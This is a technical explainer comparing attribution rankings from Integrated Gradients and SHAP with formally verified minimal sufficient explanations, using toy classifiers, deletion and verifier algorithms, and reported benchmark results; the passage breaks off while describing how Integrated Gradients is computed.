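# Do Integrated Gradients and SHAP find the minimal inputs a model relies on?

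## Attribution rankings, minimal explanations and what coverage means

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of machine-learning models by giving each part of the input, such as a word of a text or a pixel of an image, a number for its contribution to the output. Two of the best-known methods are Integrated Gradients, by Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, and SHAP, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, both from 2017. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from an uninformative reference input, the baseline, to the actual one. SHAP builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants.

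Formal explainability, a separate line of research, looks for a set of inputs instead of a list of scores. The inputs in the set must provably guarantee the prediction, and none may be superfluous. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) distinguishes selection, which explains why the model made its prediction, from attribution, which ranks the inputs by relative importance. Many users read a ranking as a selection and assume that the few inputs at the top are the ones the model relied on. Those inputs can differ from a selected set, and measuring how often they do requires exact definitions.

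### Scores and top-k sets

Nobody can simply read off the rule that a neural network follows, so this first example uses a toy classifier with a known rule. It reads a short film review, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs "negative" if the review contains the word "boring", or if it contains both "not" and "good". Otherwise it outputs "positive". It labels the ten-token review "The plot was not good and the acting was boring" as negative.

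An attribution score is the number a method gives to one token for this one prediction. Suppose a method gives "boring" 0.40, "not" 0.25, "acting" 0.12, "good" 0.10, "plot" 0.05, and the other five tokens values near zero. The top-k set is the k tokens with the highest scores, so the top-3 set here is {boring, not, acting}. One can also set k as a share of the input's length; 30% of ten tokens gives the same set.

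The choice of k often doesn't depend on the model. *Learning to Explain* (2026) compares attribution methods with human rationales, the words that people marked as reasons for a label. It follows standard practice and cuts each ranking off at the average rationale length, which is 3 tokens for the film-review dataset SST-2, 9 for the hate-speech dataset HateXplain and 15 for CoLA, a dataset on grammatical acceptability. A model may need fewer tokens than that, or many more. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) argues that the top-k features may not explain the prediction at all.

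### Sufficient sets and minimal explanations

Write v for the input, f for the model and A(v) for the allowed changes, meaning all the inputs that count as possible alternatives to v. A set S of positions is sufficient if

for every x in A(v): if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

In words, a set of tokens S is sufficient if the prediction stays the same under every allowed change to the other tokens. If any word in the toy review can be replaced by any other, {boring} is sufficient. The set {not} is insufficient, because "The plot was not long and the acting was fine" keeps "not" but is classified as positive.

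The whole input always passes this test, so the definition needs a second condition. A minimal explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one member is removed. The toy review has two, {boring} and {not, good}. The set {boring, not} is sufficient but not minimal, because {boring} is sufficient alone. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) calls a sufficient set a "weak abductive explanation" and a minimal one an "abductive explanation". It identifies abductive explanations with the prime implicants of Boolean logic, which are irreducible combinations of conditions that guarantee a function's value.

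An explanation is minimal if every input in it is needed to guarantee the class, but a smaller explanation may still exist. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small classification example in which fixing inputs 2 and 3 together guarantees the class and fixing either alone does not, so {2, 3} is minimal. Fixing input 1 alone also guarantees the class, so {1} is a smaller explanation. In the toy review, {boring} is the smallest explanation because it too has only one member. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) calls minimal explanations subset-minimal and the smallest ones cardinally-minimal. The smallest explanation is so much harder to compute that researchers working on standard neural networks mostly look for a minimal one, which may be long.

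If a set of tokens S is sufficient, so is every larger set that contains S, because fixing more tokens leaves fewer alternative inputs to consider. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, use this property to simplify the test for minimality. It is enough to remove each token on its own and check whether the remaining set is still sufficient. A sufficient set of ten tokens therefore needs ten checks instead of one for each of its 1,023 proper subsets.

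### A two-input example

One very small model makes it possible to check everything by hand. It has two binary inputs and a numerical output:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction to explain is f(1,1) = 1, and each input may take either value. With nothing fixed, the output can be −1/2, so the empty set is insufficient. With input 1 fixed at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of input 2, so {1} is sufficient. With only input 2 fixed at 1, the output becomes 3/2 when input 1 is 0, so {2} is insufficient. The full set {1, 2} is sufficient but not minimal, because input 2 can be removed. The only minimal explanation is therefore {1}.

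The example comes from *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024). Numerical outputs require a choice of how large a difference counts as a change, and that paper states a tolerance of 0.5. Taken literally, this would make {2} sufficient too, since 3/2 differs from 1 by exactly 0.5. In their 2026 paper, Létoffé and colleagues test for exact equality, so of the two sets, only {1} is sufficient.

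### What the other tokens may become

Whether a set is sufficient depends on which changes to the input are allowed. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, use a toy sentiment model that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" gets 0.7. If words can only be deleted, {nice} is sufficient, because no deletion can produce "very good". If any word may replace any other, {nice} is not sufficient, because replacing "it was" with "very good" raises the score to 0.9. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, allow words in a document to be deleted but no new words to be added.

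*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts sufficiency tests by how they treat the inputs outside the chosen subset. Baseline sufficiency replaces those inputs with one fixed reference, such as a mask token. Probabilistic sufficiency draws them from a distribution and requires the prediction to stay the same with high probability. Robust sufficiency requires the prediction to stay the same for every value they can take in a stated domain. Robust sufficiency is the kind defined above, and verifying it requires a procedure that covers the entire domain.

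Tests on language models are generally of the weaker kinds. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates attributions on six models and seven prompts. It measures "sufficiency", which is whether the top-k tokens are nearly enough on their own to support the model's score, and "comprehensiveness", which is whether the top tokens are necessary for the decision. A good result on either measure is evidence only about the altered texts tested, not about the rest of the domain.

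An explanation can pass a sampling test and still fail a stricter check. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations from Anchors, a method that accepts a set of words when sampled replacements of the other words rarely change the prediction. For a fully connected network classifying film reviews, the prediction stayed the same 99.6% of the time on average by Anchors' own measure. A verifier then checked every point in a box around each left-out word's nearest neighbours in embedding space (the space of vectors that represent words inside the network). The prediction held throughout the box for only 12.5% of the same explanations, and for none with a convolutional network. Some of the failures may lie at points that correspond to no actual word, so the difference between the sampling and verifier results could be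 smaller for real word swaps.

The boxes limit how far the input can change because, as La Malfa and colleagues point out, with unlimited changes the only sufficient set in most of their texts would be the entire text. Even a tight bound can have this effect. When each word's vector could move by just 0.1, the smallest explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was already the whole review. *VeriX* (2022) describes the opposite case, in which no allowed change flips the prediction. The minimal explanation is then the empty set, and one has to allow larger changes to learn anything.

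### Several explanations for one prediction

The toy review has two minimal explanations, which is not unusual. Huang and colleagues give a classifier that outputs 1 when at least two of its first three inputs are 1, and ignores a fourth. When all four inputs are 1, the minimal explanations are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The number of minimal explanations can grow very fast. If a classifier outputs 1 when at least 11 of its 21 inputs are 1, every set of 11 inputs is a minimal explanation of the all-ones case, for a total of 352,716. Some explanations are redundant and result from how explanations are defined. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that many of these can arise when features constrain one another and the definition does not account for those constraints.

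When sufficiency is judged over all allowed changes, a set is sufficient if and only if it contains at least one minimal explanation. A set that contains a minimal explanation is sufficient because every superset of a sufficient set is sufficient. Conversely, if we remove members from a sufficient set one at a time for as long as it stays sufficient, we must eventually stop, and the members that remain form a minimal explanation.

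A top-k set that omits part of one minimal explanation may still be sufficient, because it may contain another. In the 21-input case, every top-11 set is sufficient, but each contains exactly one of the 352,716 minimal explanations, so it will almost certainly appear to fail when compared with one picked at random. A top-k set is proven insufficient if it omits part of the prediction's only minimal explanation, as in the two-input example, or if it omits an input that belongs to every minimal explanation.

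None of this holds for masking tests, where a set of words can fail even if it contains a minimal set. Another toy model from Camburu and colleagues adds up the sentiment about each aspect of a beer and caps the total at 1. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" it computes 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 and returns 1. It still returns 1 when everything except "amazing" and "appearance" is masked, so that pair passes. Unmasking "bad" and "taste" as well lowers the output to 0.4, so the larger set fails.

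### Full coverage, recall and precision

Let T be a top-k set and M a given minimal explanation. T has full coverage of M if it contains every member of M. Partial recall is the share of M that T contains, and precision is the share of T that belongs to M. These three measures apply to a single input. The coverage rate is the share of tested inputs on which T has full coverage of M.

With the hypothetical scores for the toy review, the measures come out as follows.

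| k | Top-k set | Recall of {not, good} | Precision for {not, good} | Full coverage of {not, good} | Full coverage of {boring} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | boring | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| 2 | boring, not | 1/2 | 1/2 | no | yes |
| 3 | boring, not, acting | 1/2 | 1/3 | no | yes |
| 4 | boring, not, acting, good | 1 | 1/2 | yes | yes |
| 10 | all ten tokens | 1 | 1/5 | yes | yes |

At k = 3, the verdict depends entirely on which explanation the verifier happened to return. Recall and precision also do not measure whether the set is sufficient. For example, {boring, not, acting} and {not, acting, plot} both have recall 1/2 and precision 1/3 against {not, good}, but only the first set guarantees the prediction.

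A method can also have high average recall but a very low coverage rate. If it finds nine tokens of every ten-token explanation, its recall is 0.9 and its coverage rate is zero. Full coverage is the right standard for a claim of sufficiency, because one missing token can undo the guarantee, but it treats a near miss the same as a complete miss. It also doesn't penalize selecting too many tokens, so selecting the whole input always succeeds. Empty and full-input explanations need their own convention, since every top-k set covers an empty explanation and only the full input covers a full-input one.

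"Coverage" and "precision" have other uses in this literature. In Anchors, coverage is the probability that an explanation applies to a randomly altered input, and precision is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the explanation applies. For Cooper and Amgoud, the coverage of an explanation is the set of instances it explains.

### What "relies on" can mean

Saying that a model relied on certain tokens may mean that those tokens were enough for the prediction. Cavalcante and Rocha use this sense when they write that the minimality condition picks out the inputs "the model actually relies on", as opposed to a larger set that happens to suffice. A prediction can have several minimal explanations, although the phrase suggests there is only one. Huang and colleagues therefore also define a relevant feature as one that belongs to at least one minimal explanation. In the toy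 review, "not", "good" and "boring" are all relevant.

Reliance can also mean necessity. A feature is necessary if it belongs to every minimal explanation or, equivalently, if changing only that feature can change the prediction. No token in the toy review is necessary, because "boring" guarantees the label on its own and "not" and "good" guarantee it together, so replacing any one token leaves the label the same. In the two-input example, input 1 is both necessary and sufficient.

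Shapley values measure a feature's average contribution over many versions of the input with different parts missing. For the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the toy model of Camburu and colleagues returns 0.9, and the minimal explanation is {very, good}. The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", so the top two words don't include "very". This ranking is reasonable because "nice" would keep the score at 0.7 if "good" were removed, whereas "very" has no effect on its own. Camburu and colleagues accept both the ranking and the minimal explanation as correct descriptions of the model, but it is a mistake to read "good" and "nice" as the pair that produced the 0.9.

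*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that features ranked highly by SHAP or by LIME, another attribution method, are often neither necessary nor sufficient. Its sufficiency test fixes one feature at a time, ranked first, second or third, while a search procedure changes the others. This is a very strict test for a single feature, and it doesn't show whether the top three would be sufficient together.

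Coverage tests reliance in the sense of sufficiency, so an attribution method can fail it while measuring average contribution correctly. In the two-input example, input 2 has no effect when input 1 equals 1, but changing input 2 moves the output from −1/2 to 3/2 when input 1 equals 0. An average over both cases may well give input 2 some credit, and a user who selects only the top-ranked input could then choose {2}, which does not fix the prediction.

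## How a minimal explanation is found and verified

For a classifier with two binary inputs, listing all four cases is enough to check sufficiency. Listing every case is impractical for text, because letting just three words of a review vary gives a trillion variants with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Researchers therefore use a search procedure to propose sets of inputs and a neural-network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a proposed set is sufficient.

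### The deletion algorithm

The simplest search procedure starts with every token fixed at its actual value, then tries freeing the tokens one at a time, letting each take any allowed value. After freeing a token, it uses the verifier to check whether the prediction can now change. If the prediction cannot change, the token stays free for the rest of the run. Otherwise, the procedure fixes the token again. Once it has tried every token, the ones still fixed form a minimal explanation.

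The toy classifier from the previous section outputs "negative" if a review contains "boring", or both "not" and "good". Suppose the review is "boring and not good" and any word may replace any other. Going from left to right, the algorithm takes these steps:

| Step | Token freed | Tokens still fixed | Can the prediction change? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | boring | and, not, good | no | stays free |
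| 2 | and | not, good | no | stays free |
| 3 | not | good | yes: "clever and very good" | fixed again |
| 4 | good | not | yes: "clever and not long" | fixed again |

The result is {not, good}. Going from right to left, the algorithm frees "good", "not" and "and", because "boring" guarantees the label by itself. It then has to keep "boring", so the result is {boring}. Both sets are minimal, and finding each one took four checks.

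Freed tokens must stay free during the later checks. Freeing either "boring" or "not" alone is harmless here, but freeing both allows "clever and very good". Boumazouza and colleagues point out that, in general, two inputs can be irrelevant individually but critical together, so checking inputs separately does not justify freeing a whole batch.

The algorithm needs only one pass through the tokens. When it keeps "not", the verifier has found a text that flips the prediction by changing only "not" and tokens that were already free. Later steps can only free more tokens, so this text remains allowed and "not" remains necessary. Along with the explanation, the system in *VeriX* returns one such prediction-flipping example for each feature it keeps.

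The order in which inputs are removed affects the size of the explanation. VeriX first tries to remove the inputs with the least influence, which it estimates by altering each pixel alone and recording how the model's confidence changes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, explanations averaged 180.6 of 784 pixels with this order and 294.2 with a random one. Attribution scores can also supply the order, but no such ranking guarantees the smallest explanation.

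### What the verifier computes

The verifier receives the network, the values of the fixed inputs and the ranges of the free ones. It checks whether the predicted class can change as the free inputs vary within their ranges. Continuous inputs have infinitely many possible combinations, so testing them one by one can show that the fixed inputs are insufficient but can't prove that they are sufficient.

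Bound propagation passes ranges of values through a network instead of single values. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network with three inputs, set to (0, 1, 1), that predicts class 2. To test whether inputs 2 and 3 are sufficient for that prediction, they fix those two and let input 1 vary between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so its value lies between 3 and 5. At the output, the ranges are 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. The network therefore predicts class 2 for every value of input 1 in that range, so {2, 3} is sufficient. It isn't minimal, because input 3 alone is also sufficient.

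The computed ranges are often too wide because simple intervals ignore how neurons' outputs vary together. Suppose two neurons both output x, where x lies between 0 and 1, and the predicted class leads its rival by 0.5 plus the first neuron's output minus the second's. The lead is always 0.5, but interval arithmetic uses only the range of each neuron, so it puts the lead between −0.5 and 1.5 and cannot rule out a change of class. Tighter methods such as CROWN bound the output by linear functions of the inputs, which preserves some of the connection between neurons, but their ranges can still be much too wide in deep networks.

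Exact solvers remove the overestimate by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we know which case applies to each neuron, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes a common way to organise the search, called branch and bound. The verifier first computes bounds on the lead of the predicted class. If the bounds show that the lead is positive throughout the region, the proof is complete. If they are inconclusive and a search finds no counterexample, the verifier splits one ReLU into its positive and negative cases and computes new bounds for each.

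A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases. Good bounds can settle many of them at once, but verifying these networks is NP-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

### What a timeout does to minimality

A verifier sometimes returns "unknown" because it runs out of time or relies on bounds alone. The deletion algorithm must then keep the input it was testing. The final set is still sufficient, because the algorithm frees an input only after a proof, but it may not be minimal, because some of the kept inputs might have been removable.

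*VeriX* measures this effect by replacing its exact solver, Marabou, with bound propagation. On MNIST, where each pixel could change by 5%, the average explanation grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels, while the average time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. On traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, where each pixel could change by only 0.5%, the average explanation grew only from 357.0 to 385.2 pixels. Bounds are tighter over small ranges, so the exact solver excluded fewer additional pixels.

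On larger networks, the exact search may contribute nothing. De Palma and colleagues ran the standard procedure on image classifiers with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per check. It ran for several hours per image and found no counterexamples. Every pixel in those explanations was kept because a check did not finish, so none is known to be necessary.

To fix this, they leave an undecided input free during the later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The explanation then consists of inputs with a counterexample and inputs whose status is unknown. In a small example with nine inputs, ordinary deletion keeps inputs 6, 7 and 9, two of them because of timeouts. The new procedure leaves input 7 free, finds counterexamples for inputs 8 and 9, and returns {6, 7, 8, 9}. The user learns more about which inputs can flip the prediction, but this set is not a minimal explanation,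 because ordinary deletion had already proved {6, 7, 9} sufficient.

If the top-k pixels in an attribution ranking leave out one pixel of a timed-out explanation, that pixel may be one the verifier ran out of time to prove unnecessary. If the top-k pixels include the whole explanation, they are still proven sufficient.

### Why the smallest explanation is harder to find

For a review of 50 tokens, the deletion algorithm needs 50 checks to find a minimal explanation. Finding a smallest explanation requires proving that no smaller set of tokens from anywhere in the review works, and there are 2,118,760 sets of five tokens alone.

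La Malfa and colleagues avoid listing these sets by using counterexamples. Each counterexample changes certain tokens, and a sufficient set must contain at least one of them, because otherwise the change would still be allowed. The algorithm therefore finds the smallest set that contains at least one changed token from every counterexample so far, checks it with the verifier, and adds a new counterexample if the set fails.

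On "boring and not good", the search starts with the empty set. The verifier might return the counterexample "clever and very good", which changes "boring" and "not". The search then tries a smallest set containing one of these tokens, such as {not}. This set fails because of a second counterexample, "clever and not long", which changes "boring" and "good". Only "boring" is changed in both counterexamples, so the search tries {boring} next, and the verifier confirms that it is sufficient. The search can stop there because the only smaller set is the empty set, which has already failed.

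This can still take exponentially many rounds. The problem is to decide whether some set of at most k inputs is sufficient, meaning that every allowed change to the other inputs preserves the prediction. For neural networks with binary inputs, this problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. A machine that solved NP problems instantly would make the deletion algorithm fast, since the algorithm solves one such problem per input, but as far as anyone knows, it would not make finding the smallest explanation fast.

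Running time varies widely from text to text. For "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", La Malfa and colleagues report 115 seconds with the basic counterexample method and 10 seconds after they added a fast search for counterexamples that change few words. A different algorithm, which looks for the largest set of words that can be free together, took under half a second. On a misspelled tweet, the basic method timed out after two hours, the version with the fast search took 159 seconds, and the different algorithm took 931 seconds.

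### Faster methods for image networks

Systems that look for a minimal explanation can save time by making fewer checks or faster ones. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriX+, which tries to free half of the inputs with a single check. If the check fails, it divides that half again and continues with the smaller groups. It finds the same explanation as deleting inputs one by one in the same order. It makes far fewer checks when most inputs are irrelevant, but it can also make more. For example, if all four tokens of a text are needed, it makes five checks instead of four.

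For a convolutional network on MNIST, this search and a rule that tests the most likely rival classes first together cut the average time from 439 to 46 seconds, while the average explanation stayed at 105.7 pixels. VeriX+ also improves the removal order, which it bases on how far each pixel can lower the bound on the predicted class's score. For a convolutional network on traffic signs, the new order reduced the average explanation from 569.0 to 355.8 pixels.

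Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each check needs by running it on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike and have the smaller network output a range that is certain to contain the original output. A set that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. If a check fails, they run the counterexample through the original network. If the original also changes its prediction, the input being tested must stay in the explanation. Otherwise the counterexample results from the merging, and the method restores some neurons and tries again.

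This abstraction-refinement method eventually finds the same explanation as ordinary deletion, but faster. It took 122 seconds instead of 208 on an MNIST network with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and about 10,200 seconds instead of 23,500 on a traffic-sign network. With a limit of 100 seconds, its MNIST explanations averaged 204.4 pixels, compared with 408.7 for ordinary deletion. The sizes differ because both methods were stopped early.

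FAME, by Boumazouza and colleagues, does most of its work without an exact solver. For each rival class, linear bounds give the predicted class a budget, which is how much of its lead it can afford to lose, and give each pixel a cost, which is the most that freeing it can take from that lead. FAME can free any group of pixels whose total cost stays within every budget. In the paper's example there are two rival classes with budgets of 10 and 20:

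| Pixel | Cost against rival 1 | Cost against rival 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

FAME frees pixel 3 first because its largest share is the smallest. Freeing pixel 1 as well brings the totals to 5 and 11, which are both within their limits. Freeing pixel 2 too would bring the first total to 12, over its limit of 10, so pixel 2 stays fixed for now. FAME then recomputes the bounds on a narrower region and repeats the process. An optional final run of VeriX+ removes unnecessary pixels that the bounds could not rule out.

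The following table gives typical results. The sizes are averages, and the FAME rows include the final run of VeriX+.

| Source | Network | Allowed change per pixel | Explanation size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriX* | MNIST, fully connected | 5% | 180.6 of 784 | 175 s |
| Wu and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | 5% | 100.8 of 784 | 42 s |
| Wu and colleagues | GTSRB, convolutional | 1% | 355.8 of 1,024 | 251 s |
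| Bassan and colleagues | MNIST, seven hidden layers | 1% | 204.4 of 784 | 100 s limit |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | 5% | 113.5 of 784 | 34 s |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | GTSRB, convolutional | 1% | 322.4 of 1,024 | 138 s |

Explanation sizes from different papers are risky to compare. Boumazouza and colleagues reused Wu and colleagues' trained networks, but when they ran VeriX+ on the convolutional MNIST network, they got 159.8 pixels, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported 100.8. FAME's explanations were smaller than those from Boumazouza and colleagues' VeriX+ runs on three of the four networks and slightly larger on the fourth, a fully connected network for traffic signs. A set that FAME has not proved minimal can be smaller than a minimal set from VeriX+, because the two searches free pixels in different orders.

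These networks are tiny by current standards. De Palma and colleagues put the limit for provably minimal explanations in the VeriX and VeriX+ experiments at 20 to 60 ReLUs. The exact method timed out or ran out of memory on the largest network in the FAME paper, a small residual network for the CIFAR-10 dataset of everyday objects. FAME finished, and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels in one configuration and 241 in another. More than half of the image stayed in the explanation in both configurations, and nobody knows how much of that was necessary.

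### Text and transformers

Words can't vary continuously as pixels can, so a verifier for text needs a region that represents word changes. La Malfa and colleagues use the boxes described in the previous section, each the smallest that contains the vectors of the k nearest words. Their "optimal robust explanation" is the set of words with the lowest total penalty that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction wherever the other words move within their boxes. If all words have the same penalty, it is a smallest explanation.

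A box is convenient for bound propagation, but it also contains points other than the chosen words. In two dimensions, a word at (0, 0) with neighbours at (1, 0) and (0, 1) gets a box that includes (1, 1), where there may be no word. If the network's prediction changes only at that corner, the explanation will include an extra word that no real substitution makes necessary. The guarantee still holds for all the neighbouring words, since the box contains them.

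La Malfa and colleagues verified fully connected and convolutional sentiment classifiers with up to about 20,000 parameters, on texts of up to 100 words. They represented each word as a vector of only five numbers, which kept the checks manageable. Larger regions also take much longer to check. In a test where each vector could move a fixed distance in any direction, raising that distance from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the average time of their faster algorithm from 8 seconds to about 2,540 seconds.

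Wu and colleagues applied VeriX+ to a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which they had trained to classify film reviews. The average explanation had 15.0 tokens and took 37 seconds. In one example, fixing the words "intelligent" and "movies" guarantees the predicted sentiment of a sentence about a children's film. But they included only reviews longer than 500 tokens and left out every explanation of 50 tokens or more, so the average does not show how long explanations usually are. The vectors of the words that were not fixed could move by only 0.05, and a region that small may contain no other word. The guarantee therefore covers slight changes to those vectors but may not cover any actual change to the text.

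Wu and colleagues write that their method does not yet scale to large language models because the problem itself is difficult. Researchers have to rely on weaker checks for these models.

### Masking, sampling and delta debugging

A masking test runs the model only once, with every token outside the chosen set masked, so it is practical for a model of any size. It can also replace the verifier in the deletion algorithm, but the algorithm then no longer guarantees that the explanation is minimal.

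A toy model reads "bad" as negative, reverses the sentiment for each negation it sees, and outputs "positive" when it finds no sentiment word. It labels "never not bad" as negative because the two negations cancel out. The deletion algorithm tries masking one token at a time. Masking "never" leaves "not bad", masking "not" leaves "never bad", and masking "bad" leaves no sentiment word. The model labels each of these positive, so the algorithm can't remove anything and returns all three tokens, even though "bad" alone passes the masking test.

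The three-token set is one-removal minimal because removing any single token makes it fail the test. Removing two tokens together, however, leaves {bad}, which passes. This cannot happen with robust sufficiency, because if {bad} were sufficient, the algorithm could have reached it by removing one token at a time. Under a masking test, adding a token back can make a passing set fail, as happened with the beer review in the previous section and happens here when "not" is added to "bad". A one-removal minimal set may therefore contain a much smaller set that passes the same test.

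The example also shows that a set can pass a masking test without being sufficient. If other words may replace "never" and "not", the text can become "really not bad", which the model labels positive. So {bad} is insufficient, and the only minimal explanation is the whole text.

Delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink an input that crashes their software, speeds up this kind of search. It cuts the input into a few large pieces, tests each piece alone, and then tests the input with each piece removed. Here, a test would pass if the model still gave the same label. Whenever a test passes, delta debugging continues with the smaller input, and when all of them fail, it cuts finer pieces. It would find {bad} in the example because it eventually tries single tokens. On longer texts it tries only a small share of the possible combinations, and in general it again guarantees only one-removal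 minimality.

Sampling tests replace the inputs outside an explanation many times, but they can miss failures that more samples would expose. *VeriX* tested 100 MNIST explanations from Anchors, the sampling-based method from the previous section, by overlaying each with other images from the dataset. With 10 overlays, 85% of the explanations kept their prediction every time, but only 37% did with 1,000. On traffic signs, the share fell from 72% to 15%.

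Bassan and colleagues compared two heuristics for finding sufficient subsets, Anchors and SIS, with a verified method. Explanations from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of MNIST images, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of CIFAR-10 images. Those from SIS were sufficient for 22%, 6% and 0%. SIS was not always faster than the verified method, taking 323 seconds per MNIST image against 122. The insufficient subsets failed even though each pixel could change by at most 1%.

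### Impossible inputs and the length of explanations

The main objection to verified explanations is that the definition of sufficiency gives an absurd input as much weight as an ordinary one. A token has to stay in the explanation even if the only prediction change it prevents is on a string of words that nobody would write. Explanations may then be long because of how the model behaves on inputs it will never receive, and an attribution method would be faulted for not ranking those tokens highly.

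Some inputs in an explanation are surprising but belong there. For a handwritten "2", VeriX keeps certain black background pixels as well as the white stroke. The authors interpret this to mean that the network has to check that these pixels aren't white in order to rule out a "0" or a "3". Someone looking only at the stroke would call the background irrelevant, but the absence of ink there is part of what makes the digit a "2". Anyone worried about attacks will also want the guarantee to cover strange inputs, since an attacker can submit them on purpose.

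When the inputs really are impossible, we can use background knowledge to exclude them. For example, suppose a medical model predicts high risk if a patient is female and pregnant. If the two features can vary independently, the explanation needs both. Once we rule out patients who are pregnant and not female, "pregnant" is sufficient by itself. In general, excluding inputs never makes a sufficient set of features insufficient, so every minimal explanation found without the exclusions contains one that is minimal with them. This works well for tables with a few known rules, such as the constraints that Cooper and Amgoud study, but no one has a comparable list of rules that determine which English sentences are possible.

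Most of the work on neural networks instead limits how far each input can move, which shortens explanations considerably. Bassan and colleagues varied the limit for one MNIST network and found that explanations averaged 59 pixels when each pixel could change by up to 0.7%, and 219 when it could change by up to 1.2%. An attribution ranking would be the same in both cases, because the network and images were the same. Its top 100 pixels could contain a 59-pixel explanation but not a 219-pixel one, so a coverage rate means little without the limit used.

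Distance is also a poor measure of plausibility. A small region around a word's vector can contain points that match no word and leave out an ordinary replacement. Bounding the changes therefore addresses the problem of length better than the problem of impossible inputs.

Probabilistic sufficiency excludes impossible inputs if the free inputs are drawn from a distribution of realistic examples. However, the result depends on the chosen distribution, and the test can miss rare but real failures. One pass of deletion is also no longer guaranteed to find a minimal set because, as with masking, a set that fails the test may contain a smaller one that passes. For example, a model with two binary inputs might output 0 only when input 1 is 1 and input 2 is 0, so it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. If all four combinations are equally likely, that prediction holds with probability 3/4 when neither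 input is fixed, but only 1/2 when input 1 is fixed at 1. With a threshold of 70%, the empty set passes and {1} fails.

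## How Integrated Gradients ranks tokens

Verifying an explanation can take minutes or hours even for a small network. Integrated Gradients usually needs only tens or hundreds of passes through the model, so people can run it on models that no verifier can handle. However, it evaluates the model only at points on the line between the baseline and the input, and the model may behave differently there than in the region a verifier covers.

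### From the gradient to Integrated Gradients

The gradient of a model's output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Its size can serve as an attribution score. Another method, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the input's value, which gives sensible results for linear models. For 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 5), the scores are 3 and 5, the amounts that the two terms add to the output.

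A score based only on the gradient at the input itself can miss a decisive input when the output has levelled off, which researchers call saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only input gets a score of zero, even though changing it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The same can happen in a text classifier that gives its label a probability close to 1, because a slight change to a decisive word's vector barely affects that probability.

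Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over the whole line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturated example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 between the baseline and the input gives a score of 1.

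That score equals the change in output from baseline to input. With several inputs, the scores add up to this change, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. An input that never affects the model's output gets a score of zero.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m points, for example:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

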